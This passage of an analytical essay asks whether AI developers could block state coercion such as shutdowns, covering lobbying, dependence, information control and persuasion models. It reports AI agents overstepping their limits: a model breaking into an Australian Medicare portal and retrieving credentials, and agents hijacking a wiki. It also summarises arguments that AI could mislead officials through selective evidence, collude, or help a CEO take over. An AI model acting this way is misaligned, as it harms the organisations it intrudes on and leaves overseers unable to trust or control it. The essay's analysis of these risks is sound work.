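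Such moves are now common. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, announced in June that he would lead a new team at OpenAI (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026). In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, has tracked 98 senior members of the Biden administration who went on to companies in the AI industry. That count includes people who went to large companies such as Amazon and Meta, and it is hard to say whether 98 is a lot without a comparison to earlier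 administrations or other industries.

Companies have other reasons to hire these people. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* accepts that access to ministers is part of the attraction, but adds that former officials know how governments think, which is useful while the rules are still unwritten. Some hires have little to do with regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes companies recruiting from the intelligence services because foreign spies are after their technology. Ball also often criticized both the AI industry and the government in public, which would be unusual for someone seeking a job at either.

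Nothing reported about these hires shows that the prospect of a job weakened enforcement. Showing that would require evidence that officials went easier on a likely future employer than their colleagues did in similar cases. The prospect of a job could even make officials stricter, since a company may most want to hire the official who gave it the most trouble. An official who takes the job also leaves her post, and her successor may feel differently about the company. Britain's appointments committee banned Sunak and Booth-Smith from lobbying for two years, which limits the access that their new employers gained.

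The more serious harm may be to the state's competence. According to Financial News (2026), academics and policy experts worry about how losing these people will affect future regulation. Even without any bargain, an agency whose best engineers have all left may fail to act against a developer because nobody there understands the case.

### Money for parties and campaigns

Lobbying disclosures are a fairly reliable record of one kind of spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The companies do not all want the same policies, and some favor more oversight.

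Election money is larger and harder to add up. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors. Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, supports light federal regulation. Its filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) shows receipts of $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Three months later the total was $75.5 million, of which Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributes $75 million to the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman.

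By mid-October the committee had paid out $52.2 million. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* notes that $47 million of this went to other committees, so adding those committees' spending to the total would count the same money twice. After the November election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Its rival Public First, which supports stricter rules, reported more than $63 million. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections.

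It is unclear how much influence this money bought. Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, but many of them were running for safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Candidates who would have won anyway might return a donor's calls, but they don't owe the donor their seats.

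Politicians can also take the help and do as they like. The super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. They could not have made a binding agreement, since a contract for an official's decisions would be a bribe. Donors can only withhold money next time. A politician who thinks voters care more than donors will accept that risk. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

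Political spending can also create opponents. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Afterward, many OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Elon Musk gave $486 million to help Republicans, mostly for reasons other than AI. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports that only two of the 40 candidates he backed with $100,000 or more won. Some Democrats who now have more power have promised to restrict his businesses.

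High spending is therefore poor evidence of capture, in which an industry controls the officials who are supposed to oversee it. It may even be evidence against capture, because companies lobby hardest when they expect trouble. OpenAI, for example, enlarged its policy team as efforts to regulate AI gained strength in both parties, according to Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*.

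Most of this money is also aimed at legislators, who don't enforce the law. Blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, so a well-funded industry has a good chance of preventing new coercive powers. But existing powers remain, and a judge can use them without asking Congress. Campaign money can influence enforcement more directly where voters elect the officials responsible for it. Most American states elect their attorneys general, who can sue a developer on their own authority. But a developer would have to win over many of them. By June 2026, 42 state attorneys general had begun an investigation of OpenAI, according to The Next Web (2026).

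### When the state needs the developer

A government may also hold back because it needs what the developer makes. Suppose a ministry uses one company's model to process welfare payments, and switching to another would take six months. An official who refuses to shut the company down is protecting people who rely on the payments. She has taken nothing for herself, so conflict-of-interest rules would not apply. Unlike a bribe, this dependence requires no secrecy or promise, because a shutdown would automatically disrupt the payments.

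This makes dependence the most durable of the benefits, but it restrains a government less than it seems to. Dependence works by deterrence, so a government that is frightened enough can still act against the developer. Officials can also choose a form of coercion that spares the service they need. For example, a court could forbid a developer to train a new model but let its existing models keep processing welfare payments. Dependence would protect the training run only if the state also needed the new model, perhaps because its armed forces expected an enemy to have a similar one.

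A state that can't do without a company also has a reason to control it. It might force the developer to keep serving the government or put its own people in charge. A developer that made itself indispensable to avoid closure could therefore provoke a takeover. Even after a takeover, as Sharp's theory implies, the state would need the researchers' cooperation.

The United States punished Anthropic in 2026 even though officials were still interested in its technology, so being useful did not protect the company. The Daily Beast reported that in April, after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, the company was talking with his administration about a newer model, Mythos. The article suggested that Anthropic's hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, might have helped. The government's interest in Mythos could explain the talks just as well, and no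 public evidence shows which mattered more.

Some officials need a developer more than others do. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over how to respond to AI. If one department relies on a model and another fears it, the first will argue for leniency and the second for a shutdown. The developer benefits from dependence only if the departments that need it win that argument.

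Competition weakens all of these benefits. If three companies sell models of similar quality, a ministry can switch suppliers, so the threat of losing one does little to deter it. A rival would gain customers from a shutdown, so it has reason to help the state with replacements, outbid the leader's offers or report a bribe. In the New York primary, people who had grown rich on AI funded both sides.

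But rivals share some interests. Both super PAC networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry, so neither is likely to support a candidate who wants to close every AI company. Competition also may not last, because a system that is slightly better at finding bargains would attract more people, learn more about what they want and find still better bargains. If it got far enough ahead, officials might have no other broker that could match its offers and no other supplier that could replace it. Cotra fears that a leading company could reach a similar position.

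## Control over what officials know

Officials won't order anyone to stop a danger they don't know about, so keeping them uninformed can prevent coercion without anyone having to argue with them or offer them anything. Information control can mean withholding facts that would prompt a coercive measure, or shaping the advice officials get once they have those facts. Developers are well placed to withhold facts because they usually know more about their own systems than any government does. If officials use a developer's AI, the developer may also be able to shape the advice they get.

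### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, as part of its internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model had trouble getting the figures and found a way into the non-public part of a statistics service. The service belongs to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The model then ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

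Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The model entered the portal on 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It had begun the review after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American AI firm, in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

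Australia's leaders therefore learned of the breach about 13 weeks after it happened. OpenAI had apparently not noticed it for up to 54 days, and then knew about it for at least 29 days before anyone in the government did. The news took another nine days to reach the people in government who could decide on a response.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives the same dates for the breach, its discovery and the email. Kwon said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. When committee members asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government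 hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

None of this proves that OpenAI was trying to avoid punishment. A company determined to hide the breach could have sent no email, and Kwon's explanations are plausible for a new kind of incident. But they also mean that Australia could respond only because OpenAI chose to tell it.

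Australia depended on OpenAI for the details too. The email of 10 September said that the company's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. By late September, according to IT-Online, OpenAI was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but officials who relied on the first account would have thought the breach was less serious than it was. They could not easily have done the review themselves. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its own data for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organizations.

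OpenAI's handling of another incident looks worse. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. The public learned of the incident because employees talked to Reuters. They said, anonymously, that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than denying that executives had.

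A state cannot interrupt a two-month training run if it learns of the danger three months late. It can still act against the company afterward, and late disclosure may make it more willing to. After OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans in November for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify it rapidly of such incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects of the breach minor. Much of the anger was about the delay. A company that withholds facts to avoid a small penalty may therefore face a larger one.

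Staying silent also helps a company less when officials know it has something to report. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why in 1981. Suppose every developer must run a safety test scored from 1 to 10, and may keep the score private but cannot falsify it. A developer that scores 10 will publish. Officials then know that a silent developer scored 9 at most, so a developer with a 9 will publish too, to avoid being taken for a lower scorer. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only developers with the lowest score have nothing to gain by publishing. It fails if officials don't know whether anyone ran a test, because silence might then mean there is nothing to report. From June to September, for example, Services Australia had no reason to treat OpenAI's silence as bad news, because it did not know that OpenAI's model had been in its portal.

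### An adviser that is usually right

Even when the facts reach the government, officials may rely on an AI system to sort and explain them. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that officials will believe a highly capable AI because believing it has served them well, and argues that people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch.

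The essay imagines a busy politician who ignores her AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. Her state ends up paying $40 million for emergency repairs, and she starts listening to the AI. Later it tells her, falsely, that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She sees other evidence against him but doesn't realize that most of it comes, directly or indirectly, from the same AI. Her chief of staff has noticed that he is rarely at work, a think tank's report shows that his advice on foreign policy has been poor, and voters are writing in to demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favor, it gives her the weakest it can find.

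Reports that seem independent but share one origin can mislead even a careful person. Suppose the politician initially sees a 10 percent chance that her adviser is disloyal, and each report against him is three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would raise her estimate to almost 99 percent, because the odds go from 1:9 to 729:9. If all six repeat one original claim, they provide only as much evidence as one report, and her estimate should rise only to 25 percent. If she mistook them for independent reports, she would be almost certain that he is disloyal when he is probably loyal.

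The AI in this story can also mislead the politician with very few outright lies, because it decides what she reads first, what it summarizes and what it leaves out. She could protect herself by checking everything, but then she would work more slowly than rivals who trusted their AI and, according to the essay, would probably lose out to them. An official who checks one recommendation in twenty has only a 5 percent chance of checking the one that matters.

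Misleading advice about whether to use coercion could be mundane. The AI might describe an inspector's findings as preliminary, put a dissenting memo on page 40 of a briefing, or recommend one more round of tests. According to the essay, an AI probably could not convince people of absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3, but most people would probably accept something slightly outside the range of normal opinion. Advice to postpone a shutdown would usually be well within the normal range.

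The argument has important weaknesses. It concerns AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, and it assumes that this AI is trying to deceive the government. The essay says that its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Its main historical example is that tobacco executives long maintained that smoking was safe. The parallel is not very close, because those executives had a financial reason to say so whatever they believed. The adviser in the story could also defend himself, and his friends and colleagues would probably speak up for him.

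An AI's good record on one kind of question may also be weak evidence of its reliability on another. The politician could see within months that the AI had been right about the infrastructure bill. But if it tells her that a training run is safe and nothing visibly goes wrong, she may never find out whether that was true. She also has no reason to think that an AI that is honest about infrastructure will be honest about its own developer. Officials who kept this in mind could use the AI for most of their work and get separate advice about the company that built it. A likely objection, based on the essay's argument, is that busy people rarely keep track of where their trust came from.

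AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a much more extreme form of this dependence. In its fictional scenario, a chief executive gradually comes to dominate a government that relies on AI secretly loyal to him. The group's members guess that, if AI does not itself take over, the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 percent. The scenario requires one company with a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants power. Developers must also be able to give an AI the goals they intend, while nobody else can confidently check what its goals are. The group admits that these last two conditions are in some tension. It also thinks a sufficiently worried government should be able to prevent such a takeover.

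### How far governments already use AI

Governments use AI widely for paperwork, though it is hard to say how much this affects decisions. *The silent coup* (Dunn 2026) describes British officials who use language models to draft emails, summarize ministers' briefings and write speeches for the House of Commons. An act of parliament even includes text written by a model. The government also used AI to analyze departments' funding bids in its June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years.

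Dunn concludes that foreign software now helps decide how much Britain spends on housing, schools and border control. This may overstate the evidence, because analyzing departments' bids could mean anything from sorting documents to ranking requests. His article is based on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, so it is better evidence of what kinds of work officials give to AI than of how often they do so.

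In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants took part in a government trial of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The time saved is modest, but an assistant that drafts and summarizes also selects what to emphasize. A minister who reads a one-page summary of a 60-page file depends on whoever or whatever wrote it. Human private secretaries have always had this power, but one update to a model could change thousands of summaries at once.

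US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that xAI's model Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. He said leading models would "very soon" be on all of his department's networks, classified and unclassified. Some leaders consult AI themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in 2025 that he often asks ChatGPT and a French competitor for a second opinion.

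These examples show that developers already supply the tools officials use to read, write and think, but not that any developer has used those tools to influence a decision about itself. A department considering action against xAI could also avoid using Grok for that work, as long as its staff remember which of their tools contain it.

### Experiments with biased assistants

Several experiments have tested whether an assistant's bias affects the people who use it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favor one side. Its suggestions changed what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterward. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

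In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2024) found something similar with 2,582 people and more political topics. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce its influence. Reminding officials that a vendor's software may favor the vendor may therefore do little by itself to protect them.

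*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Jillian Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a third experiment, which was closer to an official's work. In it, 299 Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing spare city money among four public services. They could discuss the decision with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. After an average of about five messages, both Democrats and Republicans shifted their decisions toward a biased chatbot's side, even when that side was not their own. People who said they knew more about AI shifted less.

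Experience doesn't reliably protect professionals from an AI assistant's mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. The researchers designed one task, a business problem, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used it. The consultants had good reason to do well and could have found the right answer in the materials in front of them.

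The best evidence on real officials is more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. The algorithm also gave only a score, with no argument for it. Still, the study suggests that officials don't defer to advice just because it comes from a machine.

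Together these experiments support the claim that an assistant can nudge its users without their noticing. The nudges were modest, and the participants had little or no access to other advisers. None of the studies tested the situation in the trusted-adviser argument, where an assistant has earned someone's trust over a year.

### How far selective evidence can go

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) calculated the most that anyone can achieve by choosing which evidence a rational person sees. They give the example of a prosecutor who has to report truthfully but can choose what to investigate. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design his investigations so that she convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows how he designed them.

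The same mathematics applies to an official deciding whether to shut down a developer. Suppose she assigns probability *p* to the developer being safe, and will hold back only if that probability is at least *t*. If *p* is at least *t*, she holds back without persuasion. If *p* is lower, selective evidence can make her hold back with a probability of at most *p*/*t*.

An official who interprets evidence correctly cannot expect it to move her belief in a particular direction. Her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to her current belief, *p*. Let *q* be the probability that her belief ends up at *t* or higher. Those cases contribute at least *q* × *t* to the average, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero. So *q* × *t* is at most *p*, and *q* is at most *p*/*t*.

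With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, the limit is 60 percent. Suppose there are 100 developers that the official cannot tell apart, 30 of them safe and 70 dangerous. The sender can reach the limit by arranging the tests so that all 30 safe developers and 30 of the dangerous ones get a reassuring report. The official knows that only half of the developers with such a report are safe, but half is just enough for her to hold back. She leaves those 60 alone and shuts down the other 40, which she knows are dangerous. If she needed to be 90 percent sure that a developer was safe, the sender could give reassuring reports to only about three dangerous developers and still have her hold back.

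| Belief she needs to hold back | She holds back, given complete evidence | She holds back, given the best selection | Share of dangerous developers she leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 33% | 5% |

How sure the official needs to be that a developer is safe depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous developer alone is as bad as closing a safe one, she should hold back when the chance that the developer is safe is at least 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 percent (9 ÷ (9 + 1)). Selective evidence is therefore least effective when the danger is greatest, at least with an official who cares about harm to the public. An official who cares mainly about her career might think that a wrongful shutdown would hurt her three times as much as a missed danger, which would lower her threshold to 25 percent. Since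 she already believes there is a 30 percent chance that the developer is safe, she would hold back without being misled.

The limit holds only if the official knows how the sender selects the evidence. In the first example, she has to know that 30 of the 70 dangerous developers also get reassuring reports, but not which ones. If she assumes every report is complete, a reassuring one makes her certain that the developer is safe. The sender can then produce reassuring reports on all 100 developers, and she will hold back every time.

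Knowing a little about how reports are selected gives an official only limited protection. Suppose she thinks that a dangerous developer manages to produce a reassuring report 10 percent of the time, when it actually always does. A reassuring report will raise her confidence that the developer is safe from 30 to about 81 percent (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1)). If she needs to be 50 percent confident to hold back, she will always do so, and the limit of 60 percent will not protect her. If she needs to be 90 percent confident, such a report will never persuade her to hold back.

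The limit doesn't apply to the politician in the trusted-adviser argument because she doesn't suspect that her AI selects evidence against her. The experiments with biased assistants suggest that a general warning would not make it apply. She would need to know roughly how strong the selection is and correct for it every time. This is easier with a lobbyist, whose aims are obvious, than with a system that gives good advice on everything else.

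Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender chooses in advance how to gather evidence and cannot secretly change the method after seeing the results. Few companies could prove they had done this. An official who suspects a developer of dropping bad results will give its good ones less weight, so the developer may achieve less than *p*/*t*. The formula also covers only beliefs about safety. A developer that made a shutdown more harmful, for example by becoming indispensable to hospitals, would lower how confident in its safety an official must be to hold back.

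### Competing advisers

An official could also listen to someone who wants the opposite outcome, such as a rival of the developers who wants her to shut down as many of them as possible. In the first example, the reassuring reports cover 30 safe developers and 30 dangerous ones. The rival can pay for a further test that identifies one of the safe ones. Slightly more than half of the remaining 59 are dangerous, so the official shuts them all down. The original sender can restore the balance by identifying one of the dangerous developers, and the rival can respond by identifying another safe one. Each has a reason to continue until the official knows which developers are safe.

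Competition doesn't always work this well. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies the general case and shows that adding advisers can leave a decision-maker better or worse informed. She is sure to learn at least as much from competing advisers as from colluding ones only if each adviser could, on its own, supply any further evidence that the whole group could supply.

The Medicare case did not meet this condition. Anthropic told the October hearing that it had found no similar breaches of Australian government systems by its own models, and that it would report any within days. But Anthropic presumably had no access to the records of OpenAI's training runs, so it could not have told Australia about OpenAI's breach. A ministry that bought AI from several suppliers might still get advice based on the same incomplete information from all of them.

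The theory also assumes that rival advisers want different things. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that AI systems with different goals might still collude, though it leaves open how likely this is. Even without colluding, systems from competing companies could give advice with the same bias, because the companies all want to avoid shutdowns and because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

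An official also has to find time to hear both sides and then work out who is right. The same essay suggests that someone who sees two AI systems disagree might start to distrust both, side with one of them or dismiss the disagreement as a routine error. Some evidence suggests that people can do better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), two AI models argued for different answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate.

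Those judges considered one question at a time, and software confirmed that the debaters' quotations came from the text. A minister who has to decide by morning whether to cut off a data center may have neither advantage. If she asks her own AI to summarize the debate, she is again relying on one adviser to choose what she sees.

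## How many people would have to be won over

Premise 2 holds if a minister puts off a decision for one night or an agency never hears about a breach. Premise 3 requires more, because the influence has to reach enough enforcers in time to stop the measure. The number needed depends on how the state's enforcers are arranged. One refusal may stop a measure that needs five people to act in sequence, but it achieves little if the state has three other measures to try. A simple probability model helps to show this, though its inputs are invented because nobody has measured how often an AI could influence a prosecutor or a marshal.

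### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a shutdown order needs five enforcers in sequence: an inspector, a prosecutor, a judge, a marshal and a utility operator. An influencer approaches all five, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of holding back. The order takes effect only if all five act, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the influencer has a 41 percent chance of blocking it. In general, if a measure needs *n* enforcers and the influencer independently persuades each one to hold back with probability *q*, the chance of blocking it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Longer chains are easier to block, and with ten enforcers the chance rises to 65 percent.

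But the state could also arrest the executives, cut the power or block the company's chips. Suppose it has four measures, each with its own five enforcers, and any one measure would stop the developer. The influencer then has to block all four. If the chance of blocking each is 0.41, independently of the others, the chance of blocking all four is 0.41⁴, or about 2.8 percent.

This figure assumes that the 20 enforcers act independently. If they all relied on the same AI adviser, for example, a single influence could block all four measures at once. If there is a 20 percent chance of such a common failure, the total chance that all four measures are blocked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 22 percent.

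Nearly all of that total comes from the shared influence, which only has to succeed once. An influencer who works on people separately has to succeed four times, and the combined probability shrinks quickly with each success required. Adding four more measures would cut the independent part from 2.8 percent to less than 0.1 percent but leave the total at just over 20 percent. Halving the shared risk would bring the total to about 13 percent.

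The shared influence matters less if the enforcers are easy to move one by one:

| Chance of moving each enforcer | One measure blocked | All four blocked, no shared influence | All four blocked, 20% shared influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 41% | 2.8% | 22% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 83% | 48% | 58% |

If each person is even modestly easier to persuade, the third column changes a lot. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could persuade 30 percent of officials should therefore worry about premise 3, even if the officials share nothing.

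Assuming that any one measure would be enough favors the state. Arresting the executives may leave the engineers free to finish a training run, and closing one data center may leave others running. Without any shared influence, the influencer succeeds 19 percent of the time if the state needs at least two of its four measures to work, and 88 percent of the time if it needs all four.

### Witnesses and substitutes

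Anyone approached could report the attempt, including people who refuse. If each of the 20 enforcers has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the chance of a report doesn't depend on whether the influence works, the chance of blocking all four measures without anyone reporting the attempt falls from 2.8 percent to about 1 percent.

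These figures fit bribes and threats better than open argument, because a judge has nothing to report when a developer files a good brief. They also assume that the influencer approaches everyone. An influencer who somehow knew the weakest person in each chain would approach only four people, and the chance of a report would drop to 19 percent. If an AI adviser subtly slants its summaries, people may not notice any attempt to influence them, so the shared influence that contributes most to the total may also be the hardest to expose.

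The state can replace an enforcer who holds back. Suppose every step has one substitute, who is as hard to move as the original. The influencer then has to move both people at the same step, which has a 1 percent chance at each step, and the chance of blocking a five-step measure falls from 41 percent to about 5 percent. If the state can't replace the judge but has substitutes for the other four steps, the chance of blocking the measure is about 14 percent.

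Replacing an official who has been won over works only if somebody notices the problem in time. An inspector who calls her readings inconclusive may just look careful, so her supervisor might see no reason to send a second inspector. Replacing her also wouldn't reduce the risk of AI influence if the substitute got her briefings from the same AI adviser.

### Why similar arithmetic has misled people before

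Political scientists have applied the same reasoning to ordinary government programs. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied a federal development program in Oakland, California, and wrote in their subtitle that it is amazing that federal programs work at all. A program that needs 20 approvals, each 90 percent likely, has only a 12 percent chance of getting them all, yet many federal programs do get through.

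In *Improbable Implementation* (1989), the urban planning scholar Ernest Alexander concluded that the model's result depended on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case. All three criticisms apply to the chain of five enforcers. Real officials who are refused can ask again, change the terms or combine several approvals into one. An official is also more likely to sign after seeing three colleagues do so.

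Officials who think alike therefore help a state that has only one usable measure but hurt a state that has many. In the extreme case, all 20 enforcers think exactly alike, so there is a 10 percent chance that they all hold back and a 90 percent chance that they all act. The chance of blocking any one measure falls from 41 to 10 percent, because the influencer no longer gets five separate chances to win over an official. But the chance of blocking all four rises from 2.8 to 10 percent, because the state no longer gets four separate chances to carry out a measure.

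### One person at the top

A head of government can stop a measure by not ordering it, so the influencer doesn't need to persuade anyone below her to refuse. If all four measures need her approval and she is no harder to persuade than anyone else, the influencer has a 10 percent chance of stopping all four by approaching her alone. The risk of exposure is also smaller because only one person could report the approach.

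A national leader may well be harder to persuade, because rival companies, ministers and intelligence services all compete for her attention. She can also change her mind later, so the influencer would have to keep her persuaded, whereas a judge or an operator has to hold back only on the day the state tries to use coercion.

Research on military coups gives some idea of how much senior allies matter. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) classifies 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 by who led them. Attempts by "elite officers", who already belonged to the country's political leadership, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for attempts by "combat officers", who came mostly from the middle and lower ranks and had no share in political power. The researchers think that elite officers are better able to coordinate with others.

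Part of that difference may reflect better timing, since senior officers have more to lose and may wait until they expect to win. A coup is also harder than escaping a shutdown. The comparison is still a reason not to rely on the number of people won over, because a few people near the top succeeded far more often than the larger number below them.

Formal rank is an imperfect guide to who those people are. Albrecht and colleagues classed Egypt's 1952 coup as a combat-officer coup, even though General Naguib took part, because its leader, Colonel Nasser, was outside the political elite. When Nasser ousted Naguib two years later, he was still a colonel, but they classed that coup as an elite one because he now belonged to the ruling junta. In a ministry, too, the person whose judgment everyone follows may be an adviser or a deputy.

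### Judges, appeals and other governments

A single trial judge can suspend a shutdown order, which briefly makes her almost as powerful as a minister. But the state can appeal, and in the American federal courts the appeal usually goes to a panel of three judges, which decides by majority. If the influencer has an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each judge, the chance of winning over at least two of the panel is 2.8 percent, and the chance of winning over the trial judge as well is 0.28 percent.

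That calculation overstates the state's chances, because the appeal judges read much the same arguments as the trial judge. A brief that persuades her is more likely to persuade them. And if the appeal takes a month but the training run ends in three weeks, only the trial judge's decision matters, unless the higher court steps in sooner.

Heads of government don't control every coercive measure. An American president can call off a federal investigation but can't order a state attorney general to drop a lawsuit, and neither of them decides whether a county grants a building permit. Someone who won over the whole White House would still have to deal with elected officials in dozens of states, many of whom belong to the other party and would welcome the conflict.

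Having several levels of government makes it harder to neutralize coercion altogether, but one level often can't do what another can. Export controls on chips are a federal power. A state court can close a data center in its own state, but the developer's sites elsewhere keep running. A higher level of government may also take the developer's side, as the federal government may do in the dispute over the turbines in Memphis. So a developer with federal support would probably still face lawsuits, fines and local shutdowns, while escaping the measures that could stop its work everywhere at once.

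### What officers expect other officers to do

So far we have assumed that each enforcer decides alone, apart from the influences they share. But people also decide by guessing what their colleagues will do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that these guesses determine whether military coups succeed. He regards coups as *coordination games*, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer who joins the losing side may go to prison or die, and if the army splits evenly there may be a civil war. Most officers therefore want to be on the same side as the rest of the army, whichever side that is.

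The same reasoning could stop a regulator. Suppose that an agency head who signs an order against a developer gains 1 point if other agencies support her and loses 2 points if they don't. If she doesn't sign, she gains and loses nothing. If *p* is her estimate of the chance of support, signing is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*), so she will sign only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A rumor that lowers her estimate from 70 to 60 percent will make her hold back, even though her view of the developer and the law hasn't changed. Her hesitation gives the other agencies a reason to hesitate too. An influencer could stop all of them this way without convincing any of them that the order was wrong.

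Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, statistics on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and detailed histories of seven attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the side that seemed more likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. Officers may prefer to remember a political choice as a prudent one, but the statistics also support their account. Coups by senior officers, who have more control over what the rest of the army hears, succeed more often.

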